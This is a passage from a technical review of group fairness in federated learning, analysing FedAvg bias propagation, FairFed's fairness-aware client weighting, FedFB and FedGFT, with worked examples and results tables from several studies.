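Chang and Shokri conclude that federated learning can introduce bias of its own, because FedAvg can give larger gaps than pooled training on the same data. That happened in three of the seven rows. In the other four, FedAvg was about as fair as pooled training and fairer than training alone. For income and sex, the equalized odds gap was 0.021 larger with FedAvg than with pooled training, which is less than the standard deviation of the pooled runs (0.030). The evidence from the demographic parity gap is somewhat firmer, since it rose from 0.203 to 0.217 with a smaller spread. Pooling the data had already widened the equalized odds gap from 0.146 to 0.177, so averaging accounts for less than half of the increase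 over training alone.

Heterogeneity explains some of the pattern, since the mix of groups differs a lot between states in the income data and much less in the other two census tasks. But it doesn't explain the result on the photographs, where FedAvg still had the largest gap even though the clients' data were alike.

Four federated algorithms besides FedAvg were also affected, with gaps between 0.199 and 0.203 for income and sex. A fifth, Scaffold, reduced the gap to 0.099, but its accuracy was 69.5%, lower than the 73.8% that clients achieved alone.

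### How the bias spreads

On the income task, clients that were very biased when they trained alone got a fairer model by joining, while less biased clients got a less fair one. Chang and Shokri report a strong correlation between a client's original gap and its benefit from joining. Some of that correlation follows from how they define the benefit, which is the original gap minus the federated gap. If the federated model had the same gap at every client, the correlation would be perfect even if no bias had spread.

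A more direct test left one client's update out of the average and measured how the gap changed at the other clients. The test repeated this for every client in every round and added up the changes. The most biased clients' updates tended to widen other clients' gaps, and the least biased clients' updates tended to narrow them. Within a round, the least biased client's training reduced the gap and averaging then undid the reduction, much as it did for the two bank branches. The test captures only the immediate effect of each update, not how fair the final model would be if the biased clients had never joined.

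The networks took sex as an input, so Chang and Shokri could trace the bias to particular parameters. They counted 1,792 parameters, 104 of which applied directly to sex. Local training at the most biased clients made these 104 parameters larger, and averaging spread the increase to every client.

Multiplying just those 104 parameters in the finished FedAvg model by 0.1 cut the equalized odds gap from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 instead raised the gap to 0.96 and cut accuracy to 67%. Changing the other parameters in the first layer made little difference to the gap. This is good evidence that the bias was concentrated in a small part of the model, at least when sex is an input. If a lender leaves sex out, the model may still infer it from occupation or other related features, and the parameters responsible would be harder to find.

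If the bias comes from local training, correcting it at the clients should help. Chang and Shokri tested this with local reweighting, which reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.198 to 0.045 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Weights computed from the pooled counts gave a gap of 0.044, so coordination through the server added almost nothing here. The gap between racial groups remained large, falling from 0.514 to 0.367 with local reweighting and to 0.353 with pooled counts. Reweighting by sex did not reduce the racial gap, which was 0.521 afterward.

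### Later tests

A later study supports some of these findings. In *Friends in Unexpected Places*, Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024) also treated the states and Puerto Rico as clients and measured local demographic parity gaps. When predicting income, FedAvg was again more accurate than training alone but less fair by sex. When predicting employment, it was fairer by both race and sex. They suggest that most states have too few employed non-white people in their data to train a good model alone, so sharing a model especially helps that group. On the income task, methods that let clients keep partly different models were slightly fairer than FedAvg, consistent with the idea that averaging spreads bias. The study's baseline is training alone, so the results don't show whether FedAvg is less fair than pooled training.

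*FairFML* (2024) compares FedAvg with pooled training on 7,425 cases of cardiac arrest divided among four or six sites. For some sites and fairness measures, FedAvg was fairer between women and men than both the pooled model and the sites' own models.

The size of the effect also varies widely between studies. In *When the Server Steps In*, FedAvg had an equalized odds gap of 0.061 for income and sex on a 51-client census split, less than a third of Chang and Shokri's figure. Reweighting reduced that gap by 21%, compared with 77% in Chang and Shokri's experiment, but slightly widened the gap for race.

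Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in language models in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Three clients fine-tuned a shared model, and the number of clients whose data was full of stereotypes varied from zero to three. One of the two bias measures was CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one version is more stereotypical. An unbiased model prefers the more stereotypical version 50% of the time, and the score is the distance from 50 in percentage points. The table gives the FedAvg results, averaged over three runs.

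| Model | Before fine-tuning | No biased clients | One | Two | Three | One, with server reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 19.72 | 18.24 | 21.06 | 19.83 | 20.29 | 20.01 |
| Mistral | 18.91 | 17.75 | 19.79 | 18.89 | 18.87 | 18.72 |
| Phi 3 | 17.04 | 16.67 | 18.82 | 18.19 | 17.51 | 16.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.46 | 14.35 | 17.52 | 16.89 | 17.31 | 15.14 |

One biased client made every model more biased than it was before fine-tuning. One biased client also did more harm than three, for all four models and on both bias measures. Simply averaging the clients' biases would not produce this result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty reconciling conflicting data, but they don't test this explanation, and many of the differences are under one point.

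Their results don't show that federated training is generally more biased than ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the full model, FedAvg had a slightly lower CrowS-Pairs score for all four models when all the data were biased, and a higher score for three of the four when all the data were clean. FedAvg may have changed those three models less, so they gained less bias from the biased data and lost less with the clean data.

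The last column of the table shows the results of a remedy applied only on the server. The server measures the bias of each upload and gives the more biased ones less weight, which requires it to see individual uploads. Scores fell by between 1.05 and 2.50 points, but three of the four models were still more biased than when all the clients had clean data. Some of the improvement may come from smaller updates, because the published formula multiplies the new weights by each client's share of the data without rescaling them. With three equal clients, the model therefore moves only a third as far in each round.

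## FairFed: weighting clients by fairness on top of local debiasing

FairFed is one of the best-known methods for reducing bias on both the client and the server. Ezzeldin and colleagues released a draft in 2021 and published a revised version in 2023, and newer papers such as *FedFACT* (2025) still use it as a baseline. Each client trains with a debiasing method it chooses. The server then weights each client in the average by fairness as well as by how much data the client has.

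In the first draft, Ezzeldin and colleagues argue that a client working alone may correct the wrong bias. A group that is a minority in the whole population can be the majority at one client, such as a credit union in Detroit, where most residents are Black. Balancing the groups there may leave the global gap between them unchanged, or even widen it.

### One round of FairFed

The published version works as follows when the aim is to reduce the equal opportunity gap. Before training, the clients use secure aggregation to count how many people in each group have a positive label across all clients. Call these totals $P_0$ and $P_1$. Then, in each round:

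1. Each client tests the current global model on its own data. It calculates its accuracy, its local gap $F_k$ and its contribution to the global gap.
2. The server gets the sum of the contributions, which is the global gap $F$, and the average accuracy. It sends both to the clients.
3. Each client calculates its distance from the global gap, $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$. A second secure sum gives the average distance, $\bar\Delta$.
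4. Each client updates its weight, which starts at the FedAvg value:

$$\omega_k \leftarrow \omega_k - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)$$

5. Each client trains with its debiasing method and multiplies the resulting model by its weight. A third secure sum adds up the weighted models, and the server divides by the total weight to get the new global model.

Clients whose local fairness gap is closer than average to the global gap gain weight, and the others lose it. The parameter $\beta$, called the fairness budget, controls how fast the weights change. With $\beta = 0$, the server runs ordinary FedAvg.

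The contribution in step 1 is easy to calculate. If $t_{0,k}$ and $t_{1,k}$ are the numbers of people in each group at client $k$ who have a positive label and get a positive prediction, it is

$$\frac{t_{0,k}}{P_0} - \frac{t_{1,k}}{P_1}$$

In the lender's table, 40 people in group A=0 and 60 in group A=1 would repay. Suppose one branch correctly approves 15 people in group A=0 and 20 in group A=1, and another branch correctly approves 9 and 28. The branches' contributions are 15/40 − 20/60 = 0.04 and 9/40 − 28/60 = −0.24, which add up to the global gap of −0.20.

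The server has no access to any single client's gap, weight or model, which is an advantage over methods where clients must report how well the model does on each of their groups. But FairFed needs three secure sums per round, where FedAvg needs one, and the server has to rely on the clients' calculations.

When a client can't measure a local fairness gap, for example because its data comes from a single group, FairFed uses the distance between the client's accuracy and the average accuracy instead. It averages these accuracy distances together with the other clients' fairness distances, although the two measure different things. A client with only one group can therefore gain weight just because the model's accuracy on its data is close to average.

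### What the rule rewards

Suppose three clients have equal weights, $\beta$ is 1 and the global gap is −0.17.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gap | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Distance from the global gap | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Distance minus the average of 0.057 | −0.057 | −0.057 | 0.113 |
| Old weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| New weight | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The global gap can differ from the average of the local gaps. For example, it can be close to −0.17 if client 3 has few people with positive labels.

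Client 3 is the only one where the model treats both groups equally, and it loses a third of its weight. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival rule in *Fairis*, criticise FairFed for this. A client gains weight when its gap is close to the global gap, even if the global gap is large, so a very biased client can end up with more influence than a fair one. They add that averaging can undo the gains from local debiasing, because updates from clients with more biased data make the global model more biased again.

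If the gaps in the example stayed the same, client 3's weight would fall to 0.11 in the second round and below zero in the third, because the formula has no lower limit. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the standard implementation sets negative weights to zero, which removes the client from the average. If that client serves most of a minority group, the group largely disappears from training.

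The weights can also keep changing after the global gap reaches zero. If the three local gaps are then 0.05, −0.05 and 0, the first two clients each lose 0.017 in weight per round, and both will have no weight after 20 rounds unless the gaps change.

The first draft used a milder rule. It recalculated the weights from scratch in every round by multiplying each client's number of data points by $e^{-\beta\Delta_k}$ and rescaling. Client 3's weight would have dropped from 0.33 to 0.30 and stayed there as long as the gaps didn't change, and no client's weight could reach zero.

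Some later methods weight clients by their own bias instead. *RESFL* (2025) gives a client less weight the more the model's uncertainty differs between groups. *Geometric Fairness-Aware Routing for Federated Edge Networks* (2026) multiplies each client's number of data points by one minus its local inequality score. With the size of the local gap as that score, client 3's weight would rise to 0.38.

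### Why the clients have to debias first

The criticism is weaker if the clients debias. In FairFed, the local gap describes how the shared model performs on a client's data before the client trains, not how the model that the client is about to upload performs.

The shared model has the same gap at clients 1 and 2 as in the whole population. If these clients train to remove it, their updates will probably reduce the global gap too. Client 3 has no gap to remove, so its update may do little to correct the global model. It therefore makes sense to give clients 1 and 2 more weight. Ezzeldin and colleagues defend the rule by saying that the server relies on the favoured clients' debiasing to make the global model fairer.

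A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. It assumes that the averaged model's gap equals the average of the uploaded models' gaps, as it does for mean scores with linear models. In the first case below, clients 1 and 2 upload models with no global gap, and client 3's model still has a gap of −0.17. In the second case, no client debiases, and each uploaded model has the same gap on the whole population as the client measured on its own data.

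| | Global gap with equal weights | Global gap with FairFed's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clients 1 and 2 remove the gap | −0.057 | −0.037 |
| No client debiases | −0.113 | −0.133 |

The same weights narrow the gap in the first case and widen it in the second.

Even with debiasing, the argument has weaknesses. A client with a local gap of −0.40 has more to correct than clients 1 and 2, but it would lose more weight than client 3 because it is further from −0.17. Local reweighting also doesn't quite fit the argument, because it doesn't depend on the model's current gap. FairBatch, which Ezzeldin and colleagues also tested, fits better because it adjusts how much each group counts during training.

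The rule has no effect on the two university departments. Both local gaps are zero and the global gap is −0.48, so both distances are 0.48, the same as their average. The weights therefore never change, even though the server can measure the global gap. Since local reweighting does nothing either, FairFed with reweighting would be the same as plain FedAvg.

### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Ezzeldin and colleagues first tested FairFed on two public datasets, Adult and COMPAS. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants and is used to predict who will reoffend. The sensitive attribute was sex for Adult and race for COMPAS. They used the Dirichlet split by group described earlier, trained logistic regression models with $\beta = 1$ and averaged the results of 20 runs. The table gives the equal opportunity gap.

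| Alpha | Adult: FedAvg | Adult: local reweighting | Adult: FairFed with reweighting | COMPAS: FedAvg | COMPAS: local reweighting | COMPAS: FairFed with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.174 | −0.065 | −0.017 | −0.065 | −0.062 | −0.057 |
| 0.2 | −0.173 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.071 | −0.069 | −0.065 |
| 0.5 | −0.176 | 0.017 | 0.018 | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.053 |
| 10 | −0.179 | 0.015 | 0.016 | −0.076 | −0.074 | −0.067 |
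| 5,000 | −0.180 | 0.014 | 0.013 | −0.078 | −0.077 | −0.061 |

On Adult at alpha 0.1, local reweighting cut the gap by 0.109 and FairFed's weights cut it by another 0.048. The clients' step therefore accounted for about 70% of the total reduction, but the server's contribution was also substantial. From alpha 0.5 upwards, the server's step made no real difference. The formula would suggest this result, because clients are more similar at higher alpha, so their distances are similar and their weights hardly change. FairFed reduced accuracy only slightly, to between 82.9% and 83.4%, compared with about 83.6% for FedAvg.

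On COMPAS, by contrast, local reweighting had almost no effect, and FairFed left most of the gap in place. FairFed's largest improvement over local reweighting, 0.016, came at alpha 5,000, where the clients are practically identical and weighting them by fairness should matter least. COMPAS is much smaller than Adult, so local gaps may differ by chance, and the weights may reflect noise.

The choice of debiasing method at the clients often mattered more than the server's weights. On COMPAS at alpha 5,000, FairBatch was the best of three local methods under ordinary FedAvg, with a gap of −0.035. Adding FairFed narrowed the gap to −0.031, whereas FairFed with reweighting had a gap of −0.061. The third method, which transforms the features so that they reveal less about the group, worked well with FairFed on Adult at alpha 0.1, with a gap of 0.023. At alpha 5,000 the same combination had a gap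 of −0.187, no better than plain FedAvg, so the server's weights did not make up for the local method's failure.

Forms of coordination other than client weighting also helped on Adult at alpha 0.1. Global reweighting, where clients calculate their data weights from pooled counts, had a gap of −0.030 without any change to the averaging. FedFB, where the server repeatedly updates each group's weight, reached −0.019, almost the same as FairFed with reweighting.

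The improvement was also smaller for demographic parity. In an earlier version of the paper, the gap on Adult at alpha 0.1 was −0.171 with FedAvg, −0.135 with local reweighting and −0.110 with FairFed. FairFed's gap was 36% smaller than FedAvg's, compared with a 90% reduction in the equal opportunity gap in the published table.

### How reliable the figures are

In earlier versions of the paper, Ezzeldin and colleagues report results from the settings, such as the learning rate, that gave the best accuracy. This can make accuracy look higher than it would be on new data. The published table gives averages over 20 runs but not their spread. Several of the methods differ by only one or two hundredths, so it is hard to tell whether those differences are real.

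Some percentages in their text also don't match their table. They report that FairFed reduced the equal opportunity gap at alpha 0.1 by 93% on Adult and 50% on COMPAS, but the table's best FairFed results give 90% and 43%. For global reweighting, they report 73% and 2%, but the table gives 83% and 8%. The 73% and 2% fit the earlier version's table, so they are probably left over from it. FairFed's lead over global reweighting on Adult is therefore 20 percentage points in the text but 7 in the table.

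FairFed's result on Adult at alpha 0.1 also changed, from −0.002 in the earlier version to −0.017 in the published one. The first draft's rule seems to have reduced accuracy more. *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (2021), which introduced FedFB, quotes the draft's results at alpha 0.1 as a demographic parity gap of 0.021 with 77.5% accuracy. FairFed results from different papers may therefore come from different algorithms.

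### Incomes in 51 census clients

The two case studies in the published paper use data with natural divisions. The first uses US census data on 1,664,500 people, with each state and Puerto Rico as a client. The model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, and the sensitive attribute is whether that person is white. The second covers hospital workers. Both case studies use reweighting as the local debiasing method.

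| | Census: equal opportunity gap | Census: demographic parity gap | Census: accuracy | Hospital: equal opportunity gap | Hospital: demographic parity gap | Hospital: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.062 | −0.102 | 80.0% | −0.199 | −0.166 | 56.7% |
| Local reweighting | −0.066 | −0.106 | 80.0% | −0.064 | −0.041 | 56.7% |
| FairFed with reweighting | −0.050 | −0.089 | 79.9% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 55.6% |

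In the census data, local reweighting made both gaps slightly wider. Ezzeldin and colleagues attribute this to differences between states, which fits their warning about clients correcting the wrong bias. FairFed narrowed the equal opportunity gap by 19% compared with FedAvg, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is evidence that the server-side weighting helps, but about four fifths of the gap remained.

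It is harder to say whether the combination was necessary, because there is no result for FairFed's weights without local reweighting. Local reweighting didn't help by itself, so the server's weights might have done as well or better without it.

This experiment also shows why $\beta$ can't stay the same as the number of clients grows. With 51 clients, the average weight is 0.02, so at $\beta = 1$ a client of average size would lose all its weight in one round if its distance were 0.02 above the average. Wyoming, which has 3,064 data points (0.2% of the total), would lose all its weight at only 0.002 above the average. California, with 12% of the data, would keep some of its weight even at 0.1 above. A value of $\beta$ that is reasonable for five clients could remove many of the smaller states almost immediately.

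### Stress among hospital workers

The hospital data come from a ten-week study in Los Angeles, where volunteers wore sensors such as Fitbits and reported their stress each day. The model predicts from the sensor signals whether someone's stress is above their own average. The sensitive attribute is sex, and each client is one group of nursing staff:

| Client | Data points | Women | Above-average stress |
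|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses, day shift | 707 | 82% | 55% |
| Registered nurses, night shift | 609 | 77% | 43% |
| Certified nursing assistants | 244 | 61% | 35% |

Both the clients and the server appear to contribute to fairness here. Local reweighting cut the equal opportunity gap from −0.199 to −0.064, and FairFed brought it to 0.004. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points, a relative decrease of 1.9%, although the paper's text gives the decrease as 2.6%.

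But FairFed's model is poor. It was right 55.6% of the time. About 47% of the data points are labelled as above-average stress, so a model that never predicted above-average stress would be right about 53% of the time. A model this inaccurate can easily be fair, because guessing at random produces no gap between groups.

The dataset is also small, with only about 360 data points from men. If men reported above-average stress about as often as women, roughly 170 of these are labeled positive. Even if all of them were available for testing, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.04, so a measured gap of 0.004 is compatible with a true gap several times larger. The reduction in the gap from −0.199 is large enough to be convincing, but the last step, from −0.064 to 0.004, is much less certain.

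### When only some clients debias

The appendix of the paper's longer version has the most informative test of whether both client-side and server-side interventions are needed. Ezzeldin and colleagues ran FairFed on the Adult dataset with only a fraction of the clients using local reweighting. The other clients trained normally but still reported what the server needed to calculate the weights.

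The global gap narrowed as more clients debiased locally. FairFed beat local reweighting with ordinary averaging once about 40% of clients did so, and it also beat global reweighting above 60%. Ezzeldin and colleagues conclude that their fairness-aware weights are not enough by themselves.

This agrees with the simplified calculation above, where the weights helped only if the clients debiased. It also suggests that FairFed can tolerate some clients that can't debias, perhaps because they receive their data as a stream and never have the full dataset at once. The server doesn't need to identify these clients, but it also can't directly give them less weight. The loss in accuracy was small, and accuracy was at least 82.6% in all settings.

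In a related test, the clients that weren't using reweighting used FairBatch instead of training normally. FairFed still had smaller fairness gaps than the baselines, and accuracy fell by at most 1.1%. Clients can therefore use different methods, as long as each one uses some debiasing method.

These results are strong evidence that FairFed's server rule needs local debiasing, but weaker evidence that server-side interventions in general do. Ezzeldin and colleagues designed the rule to build on local debiasing. Without it, a rule that favours clients with small gaps, or one that corrects the global model directly, might do better than FairFed's.

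### Clients with only one group

The appendix also tests the case where local reweighting can't work. Ezzeldin and colleagues divided Adult so that two clients had only women and three had only men, with different shares of high earners. One such split looks like this:

| Client | Group | People | Earning over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Women | 4,384 | 15% |
| 1 | Women | 4,216 | 7% |
| 2 | Men | 4,529 | 64% |
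| 3 | Men | 8,224 | 29% |
| 4 | Men | 4,696 | 1% |

Local reweighting performed about the same as FedAvg, as with the lender's two single-group branches. FairFed improved the equal opportunity gap by 27% compared with FedAvg, and global reweighting improved it by 15%, so server-side intervention seems to have helped here when local debiasing did not.

Ezzeldin and colleagues explain that both successful methods take account of data across clients. This is true of global reweighting, but in FairFed none of these five clients has a local gap, so all of them use the accuracy fallback. Their weights then depend only on how close each client's accuracy is to the average, not on the global fairness gap.

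The improvement must therefore be a side effect of weighting by accuracy. Client 2, where most of the men are high earners, may explain it. A model trained mainly on clients with far fewer high earners would probably be less accurate there, so client 2 would lose weight. The global model would then predict high incomes for fewer men, which could bring their true positive rate closer to that of women. With a different mix of labels, the same fallback might widen the gap.

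In this test, the server reduced the gap more than the clients could, but the reduction did not come from measuring fairness. Nearly three quarters of the original gap remained, even though the server could change every client's weight.

### Equal accuracy across clients

The same appendix extends the rule to equal accuracy across clients. The distance becomes a mixture of the fairness distance and the accuracy distance:

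$$\Delta_k = \eta\,|F - F_k| + (1-\eta)\,|\mathrm{Acc}_k - \overline{\mathrm{Acc}}|$$

With $\eta = 1$, this is the original FairFed rule. On Adult at alpha 0.1, the standard deviation of accuracy across clients was 0.082 with FedAvg, 0.085 with local reweighting, and 0.064 with the original FairFed rule. Setting $\eta$ to 0.2 lowered it only slightly further, to 0.062, but widened the equal opportunity gap from −0.017 to −0.058, eliminating most of the server's contribution to group fairness.

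### Tests by other researchers

Trivedi and colleagues ran FairFed's server rule and described no local debiasing, so their results are a useful check on the server rule alone. They trained neural networks on three financial datasets with five clients. The table shows the average absolute equal opportunity gap over three random seeds, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | FedAvg: gap | FairFed's rule: gap | FedAvg: accuracy | FairFed's rule: accuracy |
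|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.098 ± 0.074 | 0.098 ± 0.074 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.161 ± 0.103 | 0.190 ± 0.108 | 73.3% | 61.2% |
| Adult | 0.209 ± 0.252 | 0.150 ± 0.119 | 80.4% | 81.0% |

The rule helped on Adult, did some harm on Taiwan Credit and had no effect on German Credit. German Credit has only 1,000 records, and the clients' models fitted their own training data so closely that every local gap was near zero. The rule therefore had no differences to act on, and the weights stayed at their FedAvg values. All the differences between the two methods are smaller than the standard deviations, so these runs do not establish whether the server's rule works alone.

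*Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare* tested FairFed on hospital data but measured fairness differently, as the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. On COVID-19 records, where the two groups were patients who died and patients who survived, FairFed reduced the standard deviation from 0.260 to 0.024, while overall accuracy fell from 64.4% to 62.3%. On a second hospital dataset, the standard deviation fell from 0.108 to 0.064. FairFed's weighting rule can evidently make a large difference outside its original benchmarks, but equal accuracy for two medical outcomes isn't the same as equal treatment of demographic groups.

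Changing server weights alone may not make accuracy more equal across clients. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on very different clients, and the least accurate client scored 20.5% with FedAvg. Changing the server's weights lowered that score by at least 0.9 points, and stronger reweighting lowered it further. The paper concludes that the fix must include the clients' own training. It doesn't test group fairness, so it supports FairFed's design only indirectly.

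### Gaming the weights

Trivedi and colleagues prove that, under a rule that rewards closeness to the global gap, a malicious client can gain weight by matching that gap while staying biased. In their calculation with three equal-sized clients, the two honest clients have gaps of 0.10 and 0.85, and an attacker that matches the global gap in every round has all the weight after four rounds.

The attack was much weaker in actual training. On German Credit, the attacker matched the global gap, but its weight rose only from 0.342 to 0.349. To match it, the attacker had to give up most of its bias, ending with a gap of 0.145, compared with 0.696 when it tried to be as biased as possible. On Taiwan Credit and Adult, it did not match the global gap within 16 rounds. Trivedi and colleagues explain that the attacker can keep only about as much bias as the honest clients already have. They accept that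 FairFed's approach is reasonable when all clients are honest.

Their version of FairFed also differs from the published one. It averages the clients' absolute gaps, weighted by size, to get the global figure, whereas the published algorithm calculates the true global gap from counts. It also scores each client's newly trained model. In the published algorithm, clients test the shared model before they train, so an attacker can't choose its score just by adjusting its own upload. The attacker would have to influence the shared model, change the data it tests on, or lie about the result. Secure aggregation would make such a lie hard to detect because the server receives only sums.

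## FedFB and FedGFT: the server tells clients about the whole population

FairFed changes each client's weight in the average, but its clients still debias using only their own data. In global reweighting, FedFB and FedGFT, the server instead leaves the averaging unchanged and sends clients statistics about the whole population to use in training.

The client and server parts of methods like FedFB and FedGFT can't be switched off separately. The closest test of what the server adds is therefore a comparison with a local version, in which each client uses its own statistics instead of the population's.

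### Global reweighting

In the simplest version, global reweighting, Abay and colleagues have the clients send their noisy counts to the server once, before training, and the server sends back weights. The clients then run plain FedAvg on the weighted data.

A client whose own data are balanced may receive uneven weights, because only the pooled data have to balance. The benefit of using pooled counts depends on how much the clients differ. They helped a lot on Adult at alpha 0.1, but hardly at all in Chang and Shokri's census experiment.

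The weights are also fixed. If clients join or drop out, the pooled counts change and the weights no longer match them, so Abay and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for systems with changing participation. The method also does not correct any gap that remains in the trained model.

### FedFB

FedFB, which *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* introduced in 2021, keeps adjusting the weights as the model changes. It is a federated version of FairBatch, one of the local methods Ezzeldin and colleagues tested with FairFed.

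For demographic parity, it relies on the fact that a group's rate of positive predictions follows from its errors:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) = P(Y=1 \mid a) - P(\hat{Y}=0, Y=1 \mid a) + P(\hat{Y}=1, Y=0 \mid a)$$

In the lender's table, 40% of group A=0 would repay. The model wrongly rejects 16% of the group and wrongly approves 6%, so it approves 40 − 16 + 6 = 30%. For group A=1, it approves 60 − 12 + 8 = 56%. If the clients send the server their errors for each group and label, the server can total them to find the gap in approval rates. During training, FedFB replaces the error counts with a smooth loss, so it measures the gap only approximately.

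Each group $a$ has a weight $\lambda_a$ on the loss for people with negative labels and a weight $2n_a/n - \lambda_a$ on the loss for people with positive labels. The server raises $\lambda_a$ for the group that gets too many positive predictions and lowers it for the other group. It then sends the new weights to the clients along with the averaged model.

Suppose all the lender's weights start at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. With two groups, the formula moves each weight by 0.1/√2, or about 0.07:

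| | Weight on people who would default | Weight on people who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A=0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Group A=1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Wrongly rejecting someone in group A=0 now adds more to the model's loss, and so does wrongly approving someone in group A=1. The weights move by the same amount whether the gap is large or small, so they can swing back and forth around the right values unless the step size shrinks. The paper proves that the weights converge for two groups, but only in the limit where clients train for more and more rounds between updates.

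Weights can do harm if they go out of date while the clients train. In *Fairness-aware Reweighting in Federated Learning*, Andrey, Erraji and Perrot adapted another centralised method, FairGrad, in much the same way. When clients took several steps with fixed weights, accuracy and fairness oscillated, and then the model fell to roughly the level of always predicting the most common label. This happened even though the clients' data were alike. Andrey and colleagues suspect the cause is that FairGrad's weights can be negative, which rewards errors on the favoured group. FedFB limits its weights to a non-negative range.

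### Local, federated and pooled training

*Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* also compares three ways to train a fair model. Clients can train separate fair models and combine the models' decisions once, at the end. They can train fair models and average them every round with FedAvg. Or they can pool their data. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the second method can reach a smaller demographic parity gap than the first, and the third can reach a smaller gap than the second.

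In one example, two equal-sized clients each have half of each group. At one client, the only feature has the same average for both groups but varies enormously. At the other, it varies little but its average differs between the groups. The combined decisions have a gap of at least about 0.21, however strictly the clients limit their own gaps. A single model that meets every client's limit can do better, because when clients have the same mix of groups, removing all the local gaps also removes the global one. When the mixes differ, in some cases only pooled training can close the gap.

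The proof assumes that FedAvg always finds the best single model that meets every client's limit. The example of the two bank branches showed that averaging may not find it. The paper's experiments, which used small neural networks and averaged results over five runs, also don't follow the predicted order. The gap here is the largest difference between one group's positive rate and the overall rate.

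| Training | Synthetic: gap | Synthetic: accuracy | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no fairness step | 0.406 | 88.6% | 0.153 | 82.9% | 0.167 | 65.5% |
| Separate fair models, combined once | 0.248 | 72.7% | 0.034 | 82.5% | 0.088 | 62.0% |
| Local FairBatch with FedAvg | 0.305 | 82.3% | 0.123 | 80.1% | 0.059 | 59.5% |
| FedFB | 0.051 | 72.5% | 0.028 | 80.4% | 0.086 | 60.6% |
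| FairBatch on pooled data | 0.028 | 72.6% | 0.010 | 81.4% | 0.036 | 61.6% |

Local FairBatch with FedAvg is the local version of FedFB, so comparing the two shows what the population's statistics add. These statistics made a large difference on the synthetic data and on Adult. On COMPAS, the local version had the smaller gap, although the standard deviation for FedFB was 0.029. The separate models did surprisingly well on Adult, where their gap was almost as small as FedFB's and their accuracy was two points higher.

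On a fourth dataset, about bank marketing, FedFB and pooled training both had a gap of exactly zero and an accuracy of 88.3%. About 88.3% of the people in that dataset have a negative label, so a model that always predicted "no" would get the same result.

Another experiment varied how much the clients differed in the synthetic data. FedFB's gap was 0.058 with the most similar clients and 0.013 with the least similar, so heterogeneity didn't make it less fair.

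### How FedGFT splits the global gap

FedFB changes the gap indirectly, by reweighting the data. In 2023, *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* showed that local gaps don't determine the global one and proposed FedGFT, which adds the global gap directly to the training loss.

Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the numbers of people in each group across all clients, and let $t_{0,k}$ and $t_{1,k}$ be the numbers at client $k$ who get a positive prediction. The global demographic parity gap is

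$$G = \sum_k c_k, \qquad c_k = \frac{t_{0,k}}{N_0} - \frac{t_{1,k}}{N_1}$$

FairFed uses the same kind of contribution to measure the gap, and FedGFT also trains on it. This works because $N_0$ and $N_1$ don't depend on the model. Once a client has them, it can calculate how any change in the model's parameters would change its own $c_k$, and the sum of these changes across clients is the change in $G$. For equal opportunity, all the counts include only people with positive labels.

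The aim is to minimise the usual loss plus $\lambda|G|$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In each round the server adds up the contributions and sends back $s$, which is +1 if $G$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Client $k$ then trains on

$$L_k + \lambda\, s\, \frac{c_k}{w_k}$$

where $L_k$ is its ordinary loss and $w_k$ is its share of the data. Dividing by $w_k$ cancels the weight that the client will get in the average. Since counts jump as the model changes, clients replace them with sums of predicted probabilities, which change smoothly.

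The sign matters because a client may have to favour one group to offset a gap elsewhere, which a penalty on the size of its own gap would prevent. However, FedGFT places no limit on local gaps.

### One round at the two departments

Suppose the college's departments share a model that admits each applicant with probability $u + vx$, where $x$ is 0 for applicants to department A and 1 for applicants to department B. The model starts at $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.6$, which gives the original admission rates of 20% and 80%.

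1. Department A calculates its contribution as 18/100 − 2/100 = 0.16. Department B gets 8/100 − 72/100 = −0.64. The server receives only the sum, −0.48.
2. The gap is negative, so the server sends $s = -1$ to both departments.
3. Each department takes one gradient step. The model already matches both admission rates, so the ordinary loss doesn't push it anywhere and only the penalty has an effect. Department A's contribution is $0.8u$ and it has half the data, so its penalty is $-1.6\lambda u$. If $\lambda$ times the learning rate is 0.05, $u$ rises by 0.08 to 0.28.
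4. Department B's contribution is $-0.8(u+v)$, so its penalty is $1.6\lambda(u+v)$. Both parameters fall by 0.08, to 0.12 and 0.52.
5. The server averages the models and gets $u = 0.20$ and $v = 0.56$.

Department B's admission rate is now 76%, and the global gap has narrowed from −0.48 to −0.448. Most applicants to department A are women, so its penalty pushes towards admitting more people, while department B's pushes towards admitting fewer. A penalty on local gaps would have changed nothing, because this model treats women and men alike within each department for any $u$ and $v$.

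In later rounds the ordinary loss pulls the rates apart again, and $\lambda$ determines how much of the gap remains. The penalty pushes just as hard when the gap is tiny, so the model can overshoot. The paper therefore recommends penalising $G^2$, which replaces $s$ with $2G$ and weakens the push as the gap closes. On COMPAS this made training much more stable without significantly changing the final accuracy or fairness.

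### FedGFT against local reweighting and FairFed

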